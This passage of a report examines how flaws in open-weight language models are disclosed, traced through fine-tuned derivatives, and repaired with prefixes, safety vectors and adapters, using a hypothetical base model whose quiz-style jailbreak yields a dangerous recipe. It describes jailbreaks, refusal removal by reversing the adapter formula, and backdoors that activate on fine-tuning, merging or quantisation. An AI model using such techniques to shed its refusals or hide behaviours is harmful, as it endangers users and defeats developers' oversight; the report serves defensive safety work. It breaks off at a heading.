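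The kernel developers went further in May, adding a rule that anyone who finds a flaw with the help of AI must treat it as public, because several researchers tend to report the same flaw, "often on the same day". The finder should still keep the method of triggering it private and give it to the developers on request. Coopersmith (2026) listed the makers of BIND, Unbound and PowerDNS, three widely used programs that handle internet addresses, as having similar views.

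Small projects have more to lose when a flaw becomes public at once, because a single volunteer may have to fix it while attackers are already reading about it. For this reason, Lucas Holt, who leads the small MidnightBSD project, wanted researchers to supply a patch with any flaw they publish. In the message that Stanley quoted, Holt objected to researchers leaving the repair to a stranger just because they had found the flaw first. ROI AI (2026), a company that took part in the discussion, argued that publicity puts maintainers under time pressure and helps attackers, whereas a private report lets maintainers work at their own pace.

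Large projects and small ones may therefore need different rules. The kernel has thousands of contributors who might respond to a public report, while a program with one maintainer does not. Even if two researchers have found the same flaw in the smaller program, some criminals may not have.

People are still using embargoes. The private lists received 3 reports in January 2026 and 22 in October, when the median embargo was about 5 days. BIND and Unbound both sent reports in May, shortly before Coopersmith named them, with embargoes of less than two days.

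Embargoes can fail almost immediately, though, if the fix is already public. On 7 May, a researcher told the lists about Dirty Frag, another serious kernel flaw, and asked for a five-day embargo. The flaw was public four hours later. In a message that James (2026) quoted, one exploit developer said he had worked out the attack from the fix, which was already in a public repository, and had not used a leak.

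### Who hears about a flaw in a model?

The student who found Heron's flaw couldn't use the distros lists. The lists accept only reports about open source software, and their members all make operating systems. They can handle an ordinary flaw in the software around a model. In March 2026, for example, someone reported a flaw in LiteLLM, a program that passes requests to different AI models, and it became public two weeks later. LiteLLM's developers could fix that flaw in the code, unlike a model's tendency to give away a recipe when someone asks for a quiz.

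*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposed a standard form for reporting flaws in AI systems. They also wanted developers to accept reports about all kinds of harmful behaviour and to promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith. They recommended a shared centre that would pass each report to everyone it concerned, partly because a trick that works on one company's model often works on others. The centre could also warn fine-tuners, but only if it knew who they were.

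Parts of this already exist. In April 2025, CERT's coordination centre published a note about two jailbreaks (ways of wording a request to get past a model's refusals) that worked on models from several large companies. CERT treated them much as it would a software flaw that affects several suppliers. A month earlier, the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Google, Meta and OpenAI, had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. This agreement is probably the nearest thing AI has to the distros lists, but it covers only the big upstream developers and leaves out everyone downstream.

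Base developers also accept reports directly. For instance, Meta's documentation for its Llama models gives separate contacts for harmful answers and for security bugs. These contacts let people report problems to Meta, but they don't provide a way for Meta to pass that information on to someone who has fine-tuned Llama.

A CVE number for Heron's flaw wouldn't fill the gap, even if the people who issue them agreed to assign one. Copy Fail had a number and a high severity score, and Debian has volunteers who look up every new number, but Debian's stable release was still vulnerable when the exploit came out. Few fine-tuners have anyone who checks new CVE numbers.

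OpenStack's practice would be better to copy. According to Stanley (2026), it sends advance notice of embargoed flaws to linux-distros and to about 100 organisations that have asked for it because they redistribute the software or run public commercial services with it. Heron's developer could invite fine-tuners and inference providers to join a similar list. Some developers already collect names and email addresses before letting people download a model, so they know whom to invite, except for anyone who got the weights from someone else.

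Such a list would have the same problems as the software lists, and flaws might be even harder to keep secret. Anyone can download Heron and have another AI system try thousands of requests on it, without the developer seeing or blocking the attempts. Releasing Heron 1.1 would also give attackers clues to the flaw. They can't read the changed weights like a patch, but they can put the same requests to both versions and look for those that only the new one refuses. The developer would therefore need to warn its list before releasing the new version, preferably days ahead rather than months.

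### Which fine-tuners and hosts would qualify?

Suppose that Heron's developer adopted Openwall's membership rules and simply replaced "distribution" with "derivative". Most of the 4,000 derivatives would be out straight away.

A bank that fine-tuned Heron for its own staff would not qualify for the list because it has no outside users. That reason is weaker than it looks, since a flaw could still harm the bank's staff, but the list couldn't stay private if it included everyone who runs Heron for their own use.

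People who publish quantised copies would not qualify for membership under Openwall's rules, because they are rebuilders. They can compress Heron 1.1 soon after it comes out, but they can't do much before then. The case for an ordinary fine-tuner is less clear. It also has to wait for a repaired base model, unless it can train its own copy to refuse the request. But repeating the fine-tuning and testing the result takes substantial work, which Openwall is willing to consider as a justification for membership. That justification would be stronger if the developer gave members Heron 1.1 during the embargo, because they could then have their own new versions ready on release day.

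The requirement to have spent at least a year releasing fixes within 10 days would exclude almost everybody else. The three-person firm that sells a homework helper has outside users and does more than rebuild Heron, but it can't easily afford to retrain its model once, let alone show a year of timely fixes. The hobbyist who no longer answers messages would also fail. Even a careful company might have trouble proving its record, because fine-tuners don't usually publish advisories that others could check. A new list would have to admit some members on trust for the first year and remove those who turned out to be slow.

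The best candidates for early notice of a flaw are companies that fine-tune models, sell access to them and employ people to maintain them. A company that runs the model itself can replace it for every customer at once, or block the dangerous requests while it retrains. But under Openwall's rules it would have to wait until the embargo ended to do either, because a sudden new refusal might reveal the flaw. That seems too strict when the flaw lets a model give out a dangerous recipe, and a list for models might reasonably let members block requests early if they don't explain why.

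A host such as Hugging Face has plenty of outside users, but it doesn't repair models. It would qualify for membership only if the rules counted another action as a fix, such as putting a warning on affected files or suspending downloads within 10 days. Early notice would give it time to look for Heron's descendants and prepare messages to the people who uploaded them. It couldn't send those messages during the embargo, because members may not tell anyone outside their own team.

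Perhaps a few dozen organisations would get onto the private list. The makers of the other derivatives would hear of the flaw when the public did, so they would depend on what Heron's developer published that day. Openwall requires enough detail for outsiders to fix the flaw themselves. With a model, outsiders would first need the quiz questions to check whether their own version gives away the recipe, but attackers could use the same questions to get it. The developer could follow the kernel's new rule and announce the flaw, but give the questions only to people who ask. Somebody would then have to decide which of them really had a derivative to test.

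## Finding out whether a derivative has the flaw, and where it came from

A fine-tuner who hears about Heron's flaw still has to check whether their own model gives away the recipe. Debian has to do the same kind of check for every new software flaw, and it starts by finding out where the faulty code went.

### How Debian traces a flaw

Each flaw has its own page in Debian's security tracker. Brockmeier describes the page for CVE-2023-4911, a memory error in the GNU C Library, which most programs on a Linux system use. The page shows which version of the library each Debian release has, whether that version has the flaw, and which version fixes it. If a flaw has no CVE number, Debian can give it a temporary identifier.

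To fill in a page like this, volunteers look for the commit (a recorded change to the source code) that introduced the flaw. If that commit first appeared in version 2.3 of a program, a Debian release that includes version 2.2 is probably safe.

The faulty code may also be in other packages. For example, a photo editor might include its own copy of a library for opening compressed files, and updating the library wouldn't fix that copy. A commenter on Brockmeier's article pointed out that Debian tracks such copies, as well as programs that have a library's code compiled into them.

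The tracker raises some false alarms and misses some flaws. Henrique estimated roughly 20% false alarms for Debian's container images. Henrique also thought Debian probably misses some flaws because some projects publish security notices without requesting a CVE number, and Debian doesn't seem to import those notices automatically. But anyone who suspects a mistake can check by reading the code.

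Nobody can do this with a model, because its weights contain no faulty line to look for. A derivative called Heron-Homework-2 probably has something to do with Heron and homework, but you can't tell from the name whether it still refuses to explain how to make the gas. Records can help people find Heron's descendants, but someone has to test those models to find out which have the flaw.

### What the hosts' records contain

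Hugging Face shows a family tree for many of its models. It builds the trees from tags in which uploaders name the base model and state whether they fine-tuned it, merged it, quantised it or added an adapter. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) used these tags to study 1.86 million models. One tree in the paper starts with IBM's Granite 3.1 and contains 146 derivatives. IBM's model has 18 direct descendants, 13 of them quantised copies and 5 fine-tunes. Only two of the 18 have descendants of their own, but the tree extends over five generations.

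Heron's developer could find most of its derivatives in an afternoon if every uploader tagged the base model, but most don't. *TensorDex* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined all 2,751,212 model repositories on Hugging Face in March 2026 and found usable information about the base model in only 25.8% of them. Popular models were better documented, but 54.3% of the top fifth by downloads still lacked this information. Models trained from scratch have no base to name, but they make up less than 1% of the total by the paper's count. If Heron's 4,000 derivatives were typical, only about 1,000 would name a base model, and some of those would name the wrong one because uploaders often copy their tags from other repositories.

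A single missing tag can also hide a whole branch. If somebody fine-tunes Heron without tagging it as the parent, other people's quantised copies of that fine-tune may be missing from Heron's tree even if their own parent tags are correct. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) describes a program that predicts missing labels, such as a model's licence or whether someone quantised it. These labels make an existing tree easier to read but don't add the missing links between models.

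The next place to look is the model card, a page on which the uploader describes the model. Laufer and colleagues found cards for 67% of models, with a median length of about 240 words, and cards tended to get shorter from one generation to the next. A card may mention the base model even when the tag is missing. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) tested how much this helps on 2,055 derivatives whose bases were known. A program that used only the recorded links between items on the host ranked the right base first 44% of the time. Moving any models mentioned in the card's text to the top of the ranking raised the average score from 0.55 to 0.83, on a scale where 1 means the right base always comes first and 0.5 means it always comes second. These derivatives were probably better documented than most, so the method would do worse on the rest.

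Some companies want a more formal record, called an AI bill of materials. A software bill of materials lists a program's components, and the AI version adds things like training data and known limitations. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, used an automatic tool to produce an AI bill of materials for each of 97,940 models on Hugging Face with more than 100 downloads. The average completeness score was 54.3 out of 100, but this was inflated because every document got full marks for items like its own serial number. Only 39% named any data sets, 17% described technical limitations and 10% contained a safety assessment. Almost all had some text in the description field, but only 211 had a meaningful description. The tool may have caused some of the gaps, since it didn't find a statement of intended use for any model.

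Even a perfect list of training data wouldn't show whether a derivative is safe. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on a small set of examples meant to teach a hidden bad behaviour. Sometimes the models didn't learn it from those examples alone, but learned it reliably when the researchers mixed in harmless examples of the same task. Someone checking the data one example at a time could easily underestimate the danger.

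### Working out a model's ancestry without records

If nobody recorded the base, a host may be able to identify it by comparing weights, since it has all the files. Comparing every pair among millions of models would take far too long, but TensorDex computes a short fingerprint for each table of weights and uses the fingerprints to find similar tables. Lan and colleagues built it to save storage space, but a host could probably adapt it to look for Heron's relatives. It wouldn't always find the parent, because the closest matches for different tables in the same model often came from different models.

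Other tests need only a model's answers, so they also work on a model that a company keeps on its own machines. Fine-tuning can change the wording of answers a lot, so *Stemma* (2026) reduces them to a limited set of choices and checks whether two models group the questions in the same way. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) uses the random order in which a developer shuffled the training examples. Later examples partly overwrite the effects of earlier ones, leaving traces of that order in the model, which its derivatives may also carry. Heron's developer could use this test if it had kept a record of the order, but most other people couldn't.

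Merges are harder to trace because they have several parents. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a test that returns a set of likely ancestors instead of just one, with a stated level of confidence that the set is complete. This test would suit the hobbyist's merge of Heron with two other models.

### An audit of public derivatives

Knowing that a model descends from Heron is a reason to test it, but doesn't predict the result very well. The best evidence for this comes from Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, who tested derivatives that other people had published. (They also propose a weight patch, but they did this audit on the models as they found them.)

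In January 2026, Han and Takahashi picked the four small base models on Hugging Face, with 1 to 2 billion weights, that had the most fine-tunes. These had 2,688 tagged derivatives, which a keyword search narrowed to 1,298. Using a language model to read the model cards, they found 362 that named the training data and 147 that mentioned safety. They then chose a varied group by hand, mostly from the better-documented models, and included some whose makers had deliberately made them less likely to refuse requests. The main test covered 14 models from two families, based on Meta's Llama-3.2-1B and Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B.

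They used 15 public benchmarks with 12,538 prompts in total and gave each model four scores. The Safety score measures how well a model resists harmful requests, and the Cyber score measures how well it resists requests for help with computer attacks. The Excess score penalises a model for refusing harmless requests, and the General score measures knowledge and reasoning. They used about 60% of the prompts to make the patch, so the scores come from the other 40%.

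The Safety score is 100 minus the percentage of harmful requests that succeed, averaged over five benchmarks. The instruction-trained Llama model scored 55.8, so about 44% of the requests succeeded before anyone fine-tuned it. The other eight models in that family compared with it as follows.

| Model | Purpose | Change in Safety score | Difference in weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | original, without instruction training | −17.5 | 18.3% |
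| Aegis-SFT-DPO | conversation, using content-safety data | −14.2 | 18.3% |
| Instruct-v2-FC | calling other programs | −5.7 | 1.3% |
| code-instruct | writing code | −3.1 | 18.3% |
| CyberXP_Agent | assessing computer threats | −2.0 | 3.8% |
| Abliterated | removing refusals | −1.9 | 3.4% |
| APIGen-FC | calling other programs | −1.1 | 0.9% |
| Vikhr-Instruct | step-by-step answers | +6.2 | 2.4% |

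The average loss was 4.9 points, but that includes the first model in the table, which never had the safety training that the others might have lost. Meta made the instruction-trained model from it, rather than the reverse. Han and Takahashi included it partly to see whether their patch would help it. It seems better to leave it out when measuring how fine-tuning affects safety, and the average loss among the other seven is about 3.1 points.

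Even that may be too high. The last column shows how much one table of weights in each model differs from the same table in the instruction-trained version. Aegis-SFT-DPO and code-instruct both differ by 18.3%, the same as the original model, while the other five differ by less than 4%. The makers of these two most likely started from the original model. If so, they didn't damage Meta's safety training, because their models never had it. The other five lost about 0.9 points on average.

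Results varied widely around that small average. Among those five, Instruct-v2-FC lost 5.7 points and Vikhr-Instruct gained 6.2. The models' labels were no help in predicting the results. Abliterated, whose maker set out to remove its refusals, lost only 1.9 points, while Aegis-SFT-DPO, which was trained on content-safety data, did far worse. Two models for calling other programs also lost quite different amounts.

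In the Qwen family, the average Safety score rose by 0.7 points, but one coding model lost 13.5 and another derivative gained 18.5. The derivative that gained also became much worse at answering harmless questions, losing 29.7 points on Excess. A model that refused everything would get a perfect Safety score. Scores also varied among derivatives of larger models. Of four derivatives of Llama-3.1-8B, a coding model lost 13.3 points on Safety and a model for detecting unsafe content gained 11.9.

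I would be wrong to treat any of these numbers as exact, since three language models judged the answers and often disagreed.

On about 276,000 answers from patched models, all three judges agreed only 22.4% of the time. The majority sometimes counted an attack as successful even though the answer began with an apology and a refusal. A difference of one or two points therefore means little, though differences of 13 points are harder to dismiss. The derivatives also weren't a random sample, so we can't infer from the averages how safe Hugging Face's models are in general. The audit does establish that derivatives of the same base can behave very differently, so someone has to test each one.

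### Which flaws pass from base to derivative

Researchers have known since 2023 that fine-tuning can weaken safety by accident. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) summarises the early experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-Chat. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples was enough to make both models comply with most harmful requests, and popular harmless data sets also weakened their refusals, though less.

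Both models are now obsolete, but the problem remains. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) took models that complied with none of the harmful requests in a test and fine-tuned them on 100 harmless examples. Choosing examples that conflicted less with the safety training reduced one model's rate of compliance with harmful requests from 83% to 54%. Even with the least conflicting examples, every model complied more than 52% of the time. Fine-tuning clearly introduced the flaw in these models.

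How much fine-tuning weakens safety depends on the model and the data. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that training on school maths problems substantially weakened safety in two models, but less than harmful data did. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) found uneven effects across models and languages, and gentler training settings didn't prevent them. A good safety result for the base model is therefore weak evidence that its derivatives are safe, but *TamperBench* (2026) points out that people often test only the base model.

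Derivatives also inherit flaws from their base models. In *One Leak Away* (2025), researchers developed attacks on several pretrained models and tried them on five fine-tuned versions of each. The attacks worked significantly better on models fine-tuned from the one they were developed on. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) offer a likely reason in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*. They found that an attack on one model is more likely to work on another if both represent text in similar ways internally, as a base and its derivative usually do. But attacks sometimes work on unrelated models too, so a shared weakness doesn't prove that one model descends from another.

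Further training can weaken an inherited flaw without removing it. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), researchers planted a hidden behaviour in a model and then fine-tuned it to sort news articles. The trigger still produced the behaviour about 40% of the time. The model sorted articles almost as well as one without the hidden behaviour, so an ordinary accuracy test would probably have missed the problem.

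### Comparing a derivative with its base

The simplest way to tell whether a flaw was inherited or introduced is to run the same test on the original model and the derivative. If both fail, the flaw was probably inherited, and if only the derivative fails, it was probably introduced. This resembles regression testing in software, where engineers rerun old tests after changing a program. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists safety regression tests among the defences for fine-tuned models, and *SafeTune* (2026) is a software library for auditing such models.

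To test its homework helper, the three-person firm first needs the exact version of Heron that it started from, because Heron 1.1 would give a different comparison. It then writes 100 quiz-style requests for the recipe and 100 plain ones. It should add some harmless chemistry questions, in case the model only looks safe because it refuses everything.

The firm sends every request to both models with the same instructions and settings. Whoever judges the answers shouldn't know which model wrote them, and a person should read the doubtful ones. If customers use a quantised copy, the firm has to test that copy too. The results might look like this:

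| Who gives away the recipe? | Quiz requests | Plain requests |
|---|---|---|
| Both models | 70 | 1 |
| Only Heron | 10 | 1 |
| Only the homework helper | 4 | 30 |
| Neither | 16 | 68 |

On the quiz requests, Heron fails 80 times and the homework helper 74 times, with 70 failures in common. The firm has inherited this flaw. Its fine-tuning may have helped slightly, but the difference could easily be chance. Heron alone failed on 10 requests and the homework helper alone on 4. If the fine-tuning had made no difference, a split at least that uneven would happen about 18% of the time.

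On the plain requests, Heron fails twice and the homework helper 31 times. Here the split is 30 to 1, which would happen by chance about once in 34 million tries. The firm has introduced a second flaw, and Heron's developer wouldn't have found it by testing Heron. (These calculations treat the requests as independent. If the firm wrote one request and changed a word or two each time, its evidence would be much weaker.)

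The firm needs results for each request, because averages can hide which failures came from the base model. In the audit, Instruct-v2-FC failed on about 49.9% of harmful requests and its base on about 44.2%. Given these published averages, the derivative could have kept all of its base's failures and added 5.7 percentage points of new ones, or the two models could have failed on completely different requests, which would make all of the derivative's failures new.

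### Where the comparison fails

A merge has several parents, so the hobbyist's model needs to be compared with each of them. If only Heron fails the quiz test, the flaw probably came from Heron. If two parents fail, the test can't show which one passed it on, and perhaps both did. If none fails, the merging probably introduced the flaw.

Long chains cause a similar problem. If one person introduces a flaw in a fine-tune of Heron and a second person inherits it by building on that fine-tune, comparing only the last model with Heron would make the second person look responsible. The comparison has to include every model in between, and some of them may no longer be available.

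Undocumented training can lead the firm to compare a derivative with the wrong base model. Anyone who compared Aegis-SFT-DPO with Meta's instruction-trained model would conclude that its maker had damaged the safety training. But if the maker started from the original model, which had no safety training to damage, the right comparison would show a small improvement of about 3 points.

A derivative that has lost nearly all its refusals will fail the quiz test, as Heron does, but it would have failed even if Heron did not have the flaw. The plain requests help identify such derivatives, because a model that answers most of them has a wider problem than the one the student found.

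A flaw is hardest to trace when someone has deliberately hidden it in the base model. Researchers have built models that behave normally until somebody fine-tunes them (*Poison-then-Hide*, 2026, which used image models), merges them (*Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models*, 2026), or compresses them (*Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, 2026). The base passes the test that the derivative fails, so the modification appears to have introduced the flaw even though the cause is in the base. A fine-tuner who suspects this could repeat the same fine-tuning or compression on an unrelated base. If that model stays safe, the first base is worth examining more closely, but one such result wouldn't prove tampering.

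## Repairing a derivative's weights

The three-person firm now knows that its homework helper has two flaws. The helper inherited the quiz flaw from Heron, and the firm's own fine-tuning made it vulnerable to plain requests. If the helper were an ordinary program, somebody would write a patch. Researchers disagree about whether anyone can patch a model.

### The case against patching

*Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody can yet patch a language model reliably. Nobody can connect particular weights to a particular behaviour, as a programmer can with lines of code, so repairs have to change that behaviour indirectly, through more training or arithmetic on the weights.

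A light repair, such as a short round of fine-tuning on refusals, may not remove the flaw and sometimes only makes it harder to detect. If the firm trains its helper to refuse the student's quiz questions, the helper might pass the firm's whole quiz test and still give the recipe to someone who asks for it as a crossword.

Zingg and colleagues conclude that only retraining a model from scratch can make certain that a flaw is gone. Retraining costs too much to do for every flaw, and most fine-tuners don't have the training data. Even retraining doesn't seem to make it certain, because Zingg and colleagues also point out that a model trained only on harmless data can produce harmful answers.

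If someone has changed a model, an upstream fix may no longer work on it, or may break it. Debian's maintainers have the same trouble with old versions of programs, but they usually find out at once, because the tool that applies a patch reports an error if the lines it has to replace have changed. Adding a table of changes to a model's weights produces no such error as long as the tables are the same size. The result could be a model that produces nonsense, or one that seems fine but no longer refuses anything, and only testing will show which.

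This is a good argument against ever declaring a model fixed, but a weaker one against trying to repair it. Debian's fixes are sometimes incomplete too, which is why it has a numbering rule for second attempts. A repair that stops most of the dangerous answers is worth having if the people who release it are honest about the ones it doesn't stop.

### The options, from cheapest to most expensive

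| Repair | Who can make it | What they need | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter around the model | Whoever runs the model | Only the requests and answers | Switch it off |
| Learned prefix | The fine-tuner, or anyone else with the weights | The flawed model's weights and a safer model's answers | Leave out the prefix |
| Adapter or safety vector | The base developer, or anyone else with the base model | The base model's weights, and a derivative with tables of the same size | Unload the adapter, or go back to the old file |
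| Fine-tuning again | The fine-tuner | A repaired base, the fine-tuning data and computing time | Go back to the old model |

A filter is a separate program, often a small model, that checks each request or answer and blocks the dangerous ones. The firm runs the homework helper on its own servers, so it could add a filter today. The filter wouldn't affect how well the helper does maths, though it might block some harmless chemistry homework.

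But a filter protects only the people who use the model through it. As Zingg and colleagues note, nobody can force users to keep a filter on a model they run on their own machines. So the hobbyist whose Heron merge is downloaded every day can't protect anyone with a filter.

Adding a standing instruction that tells the model to answer safely takes even less work. In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) tried this on three models that complied with 68% to 70% of harmful requests. The instruction reduced compliance to 28% in one model, 40% in another and 57% in the third. But when the researchers used jailbreaks, all three models complied every time, with or without the instruction. An instruction or a filter is therefore reasonable to add on the first day, while somebody works on the model.

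### A learned prefix

Arif and colleagues are more hopeful about patching than Zingg's group. They want developers to send out small safety patches between major versions of a model, as software companies do.

A model first turns each token in a request (a word or piece of a word) into a list of numbers. In Llama-2-7B, each list has 4,096 numbers. The patch is 50 extra lists that go in front of every request. A training program finds the numbers in these lists without changing the model's weights, and the lists don't stand for actual words. The patch has 50 × 4,096 = 204,800 numbers, which adds 0.003% to Llama-2-7B's about 6.7 billion weights.

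To train the prefix, Arif and colleagues need a safer model to imitate, but they don't need its weights, only its written answers. Call the prefix *P*, a request *x* and the safer model's answer *y*. The program first adjusts *P* to make this sum as small as possible:

*L*(*P*) = −Σ log *p*(*yₜ* | *P*, *x*, *y*₁ … *yₜ*₋₁)

Here *p* is the probability that the flawed model, with the prefix in front, assigns to the next token of the safer answer. Minimising the sum makes the flawed model more likely to write that answer.

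Then the program compares pairs of answers to the same request: a good one, *g*, from the safer model and a bad one, *b*, from the flawed model. For the refusal experiment, the researchers kept a pair only if another model judged *g* safe and *b* unsafe. If *p* is now the probability of an answer without the prefix, and *q* the probability with it, the program calculates

*r* = log(*q*(*g*) / *p*(*g*)) − log(*q*(*b*) / *p*(*b*))

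and minimises −log *σ*(*βr*), where *σ*(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ) and *β* is usually 0.1. If the prefix doubles the probability of the refusal and halves the probability of the recipe, *r* goes from 0 to about 1.39 and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.626. Both stages turned out to be necessary. In a test on toxic language, imitation alone barely reduced the toxicity, while comparison alone reduced it but damaged the writing.

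With the prefix, the three compliant models complied with none of 320 harmful requests. Three types of jailbreak that had always worked before also failed every time.

Those zeros look slightly suspicious. For all three models, the patched version's fluency score matches the safer model's to four decimal places. Two different models that pick their words partly at random shouldn't match so exactly, unless both kept repeating one stock refusal or somebody copied a figure into the wrong row. The experiment also didn't count refusals of harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would get the same zeros.

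Arif and colleagues checked general ability after patching models against toxic language. On MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, Llama-2-7B fell from 45.7% to 45.1% and Llama-3-8B from 66.0% to 65.9%. Aya-23, a multilingual model, fell from 49.4% to 44.0%, a drop its users would probably notice.

The main attraction of a prefix is that it is quick to train and small. Training one took 1,079 examples and about 1.7 hours on a graphics processor, compared with roughly 96 processor-hours to train the safer model. The finished file was 4.7 megabytes, compared with 13 gigabytes for the whole model. The refusal tests used models in 4-bit form, so a prefix can also repair a quantised copy. An ordinary adapter reduced toxic language slightly more than the prefix did, by 73% compared with 69%, but it had about 200 times as many parameters to train.

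### Adding a safety vector

A prefix affects the model's behavior but leaves the damaged weights in place. *Language Models are Homer Simpson!* (Bhardwaj, Do and Poria, 2024) introduces RESTA, a method that changes the weights themselves.

They start from a base model that refuses harmful requests, with weights *H*. They fine-tune a copy on 100 harmful questions with helpful answers, until it stops refusing, and call the new weights *U*. The safety vector is the difference between them:

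*s* = *H* − *U*

It has as many numbers as the model has weights. To repair a derivative with weights *D*, they add half of the vector:

*D*′ = *D* + *γs*, with *γ* = 0.5

Subtracting the original model, from before any safety training, would avoid the work of making a dangerous one, but the difference would also contain everything the base model learned about following instructions. Adding that difference could interfere with the derivative's own training.

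To see why adding *s* might work, suppose the fine-tuner wanted a model *G*, and the fine-tuning also pushed the weights some distance *λ* in the unsafe direction. Then *D* = *G* − *λs*, and after the repair

*D*′ = *G* − (*λ* − *γ*)*s*

If *γ* equals *λ*, the fine-tuner gets exactly the model they wanted. If *λ* is larger, some of the damage remains, and if it is smaller, the repair overshoots. Nobody knows *λ* for a particular derivative, and real damage may not lie exactly along *s*.

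Bhardwaj and colleagues tested RESTA on derivatives of Llama-2-7B-Chat that they had trained for Chinese, Hindi, English, code and maths. The share of harmful answers fell from 18.6% to 5.1% for derivatives made with adapters, and from 9.2% to 1.5% for those with all their weights fine-tuned. The derivatives kept most of their task performance. An optional step sets a random 30% of the fine-tuner's changes to zero and multiplies the rest by 1/0.7, which keeps their total about the same. This can help because many of the changes are redundant. *LSSF* (2026) takes a related approach and adds only a compressed part of the safety vector to the derivative.

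RESTA's main weakness is its fixed strength, as Li, He and colleagues (2026) found in *TRACE* when they compared it with their own method. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on three collections of harmful examples and then applied RESTA. After the repair, the model trained on 100 examples gave safe answers 99% of the time, while those trained on 500 and 1,000 examples did so only 15% and 8% of the time. The collections differed in more than size, but this is roughly what the formula predicts when *λ* grows and *γ* doesn't.

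As Li and colleagues increased the strength of the safety vector, the safety of a derivative trained on harmful data rose from 10.5% to 74.4%, but a harmless derivative's score at summarising conversations fell from 50.4% to 6.3%. A developer who published one safety vector for all 4,000 derivatives of Heron would have to choose a strength without knowing which kind of derivative each person had.

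### One small adapter for many derivatives

The Safety Direction Adapter, by Han and Takahashi, is much smaller than a full safety vector. It is extracted once from the base model and can then be added to any derivative with weight tables of the same size.

To make it, they give the base model thousands of harmful and harmless prompts and record the list of numbers inside each layer at the end of each prompt. They average the lists for harmful prompts, subtract the average for harmless ones and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction *v* for each layer, along which the model's internal numbers differ most clearly between the two kinds of prompt. For each table of weights *W* that writes into the layer's list, the patch is

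Δ*W* = *λv*(*v*ᵀ*W*)

The original table turns an input *x* into an output *Wx*. The patched table turns it into *Wx* + *λv*(*v*ᵀ*Wx*), where *λ* is a strength that Han and Takahashi choose, unlike the unknown *λ* in RESTA. The part in brackets measures how far the original output points along *v*, and the patch adds *λ* times that amount in the same direction. In the main version *λ* is 0.2, so the patch makes any signal of harm the model already has 20% stronger and leaves the rest of the output unchanged.

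The patch for each table is one column multiplied by one row, so a 4,096 by 4,096 table requires storing 8,192 numbers, an eighth as many as the example adapter near the start of this report. Extraction takes a minute or two on a single graphics processor. Han and Takahashi calculate Δ*W* from the base model's tables and add the same numbers to every derivative, so the 20% is exact only for the base model. Anyone who dislikes the result can unload the adapter.

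They tried it on the public derivatives from their audit and on two families of larger models. The table shows the average change in points. A minus sign under Excess means the models refused more harmless requests.

| Derivatives of | Safety | Cyber | Excess | General | Average of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B (8 models) | +8.5 | +2.9 | −2.1 | 0.0 | +2.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B (4 models) | +3.5 | +9.0 | −1.9 | +0.7 | +2.8 |
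| Llama-3.1-8B (4 models) | +1.3 | +3.9 | −4.4 | +1.6 | +0.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B (4 models) | +5.6 | +3.1 | −7.6 | −2.5 | −0.4 |

Before patching, the small Llama derivatives averaged 4.2 points below their base model across the four scores. The patch recovered 2.3 of those points, or about 55%. The small Qwen derivatives were 7.7 points behind and recovered 2.8, or 36%.

These percentages overstate how complete the repair was. The Llama derivatives' largest loss was 9.5 points on General, and the patch recovered none of it. The Qwen derivatives had mainly become worse at answering harmless questions, by 20.1 points, and the patch made them slightly worse still. The averages rose mostly because the patched models became safer than their base models, which offset losses that the patch didn't repair.

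The Safety score is more informative by itself. For the small Llama derivatives, it rose from 50.9 to 59.3, above the base model's 55.8. That is a real improvement for a fix that takes two minutes to make, but about 41% of harmful requests still succeeded, down from 49%.

The results for larger models are less encouraging. The 8-billion-weight Llama derivatives gained little, and the 27-billion-weight Qwen derivatives became safer but refused many more harmless requests and lost some general ability. Han and Takahashi also tried six versions of the patch. Their main version ranked second on the small Llama models and first on the small Qwen models, so someone who had to choose a version in advance might get worse results.

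The patch also harmed some derivatives, which the averages don't show. Three of the eight small Llama models scored lower overall after the patch, including Vikhr-Instruct, which lost 1.8 points. When Han and Takahashi extracted the direction again with a different set of harmless prompts, Vikhr gained 0.5 points. Fine-tuners could probably get better results by adapting the patch to their own models, but then each would have to do the work that a shared patch was meant to save.

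On the same small Llama models, RESTA raised Safety by 5.9 points, less than the adapter's 8.5. But it reduced needless refusals by 1.6 points, while the adapter increased them. The two methods had the same overall gain. A third method, SafetyLock, which changes the model's internal numbers while it runs, raised Safety by 5.8 points but worsened Excess by 13.8 and General by 6.2. Because the judges in this study disagreed so often, the gap between RESTA and the adapter is too small to settle which is better. A firm that sells to schools might well prefer RESTA for its fewer needless refusals, since pupils have many legitimate questions about chemicals.

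Han and Takahashi do not claim that their patch withstands a determined attacker. Their test requests came from the same benchmarks as the requests used to make the patch. They also didn't try attacks that reword a request repeatedly until the model complies; the student who found Heron's flaw needed to reword a request only once.

The method can also be misused. With a minus sign and *λ* = 1, the same formula deletes the direction from the tables, a technique people already use to remove refusals from models. Han and Takahashi therefore plan to release their adapters in stages, after a review. This is sensible, but it won't delay anyone for long if they can extract the direction from a public model in two minutes.

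### Training the patch on damaged models

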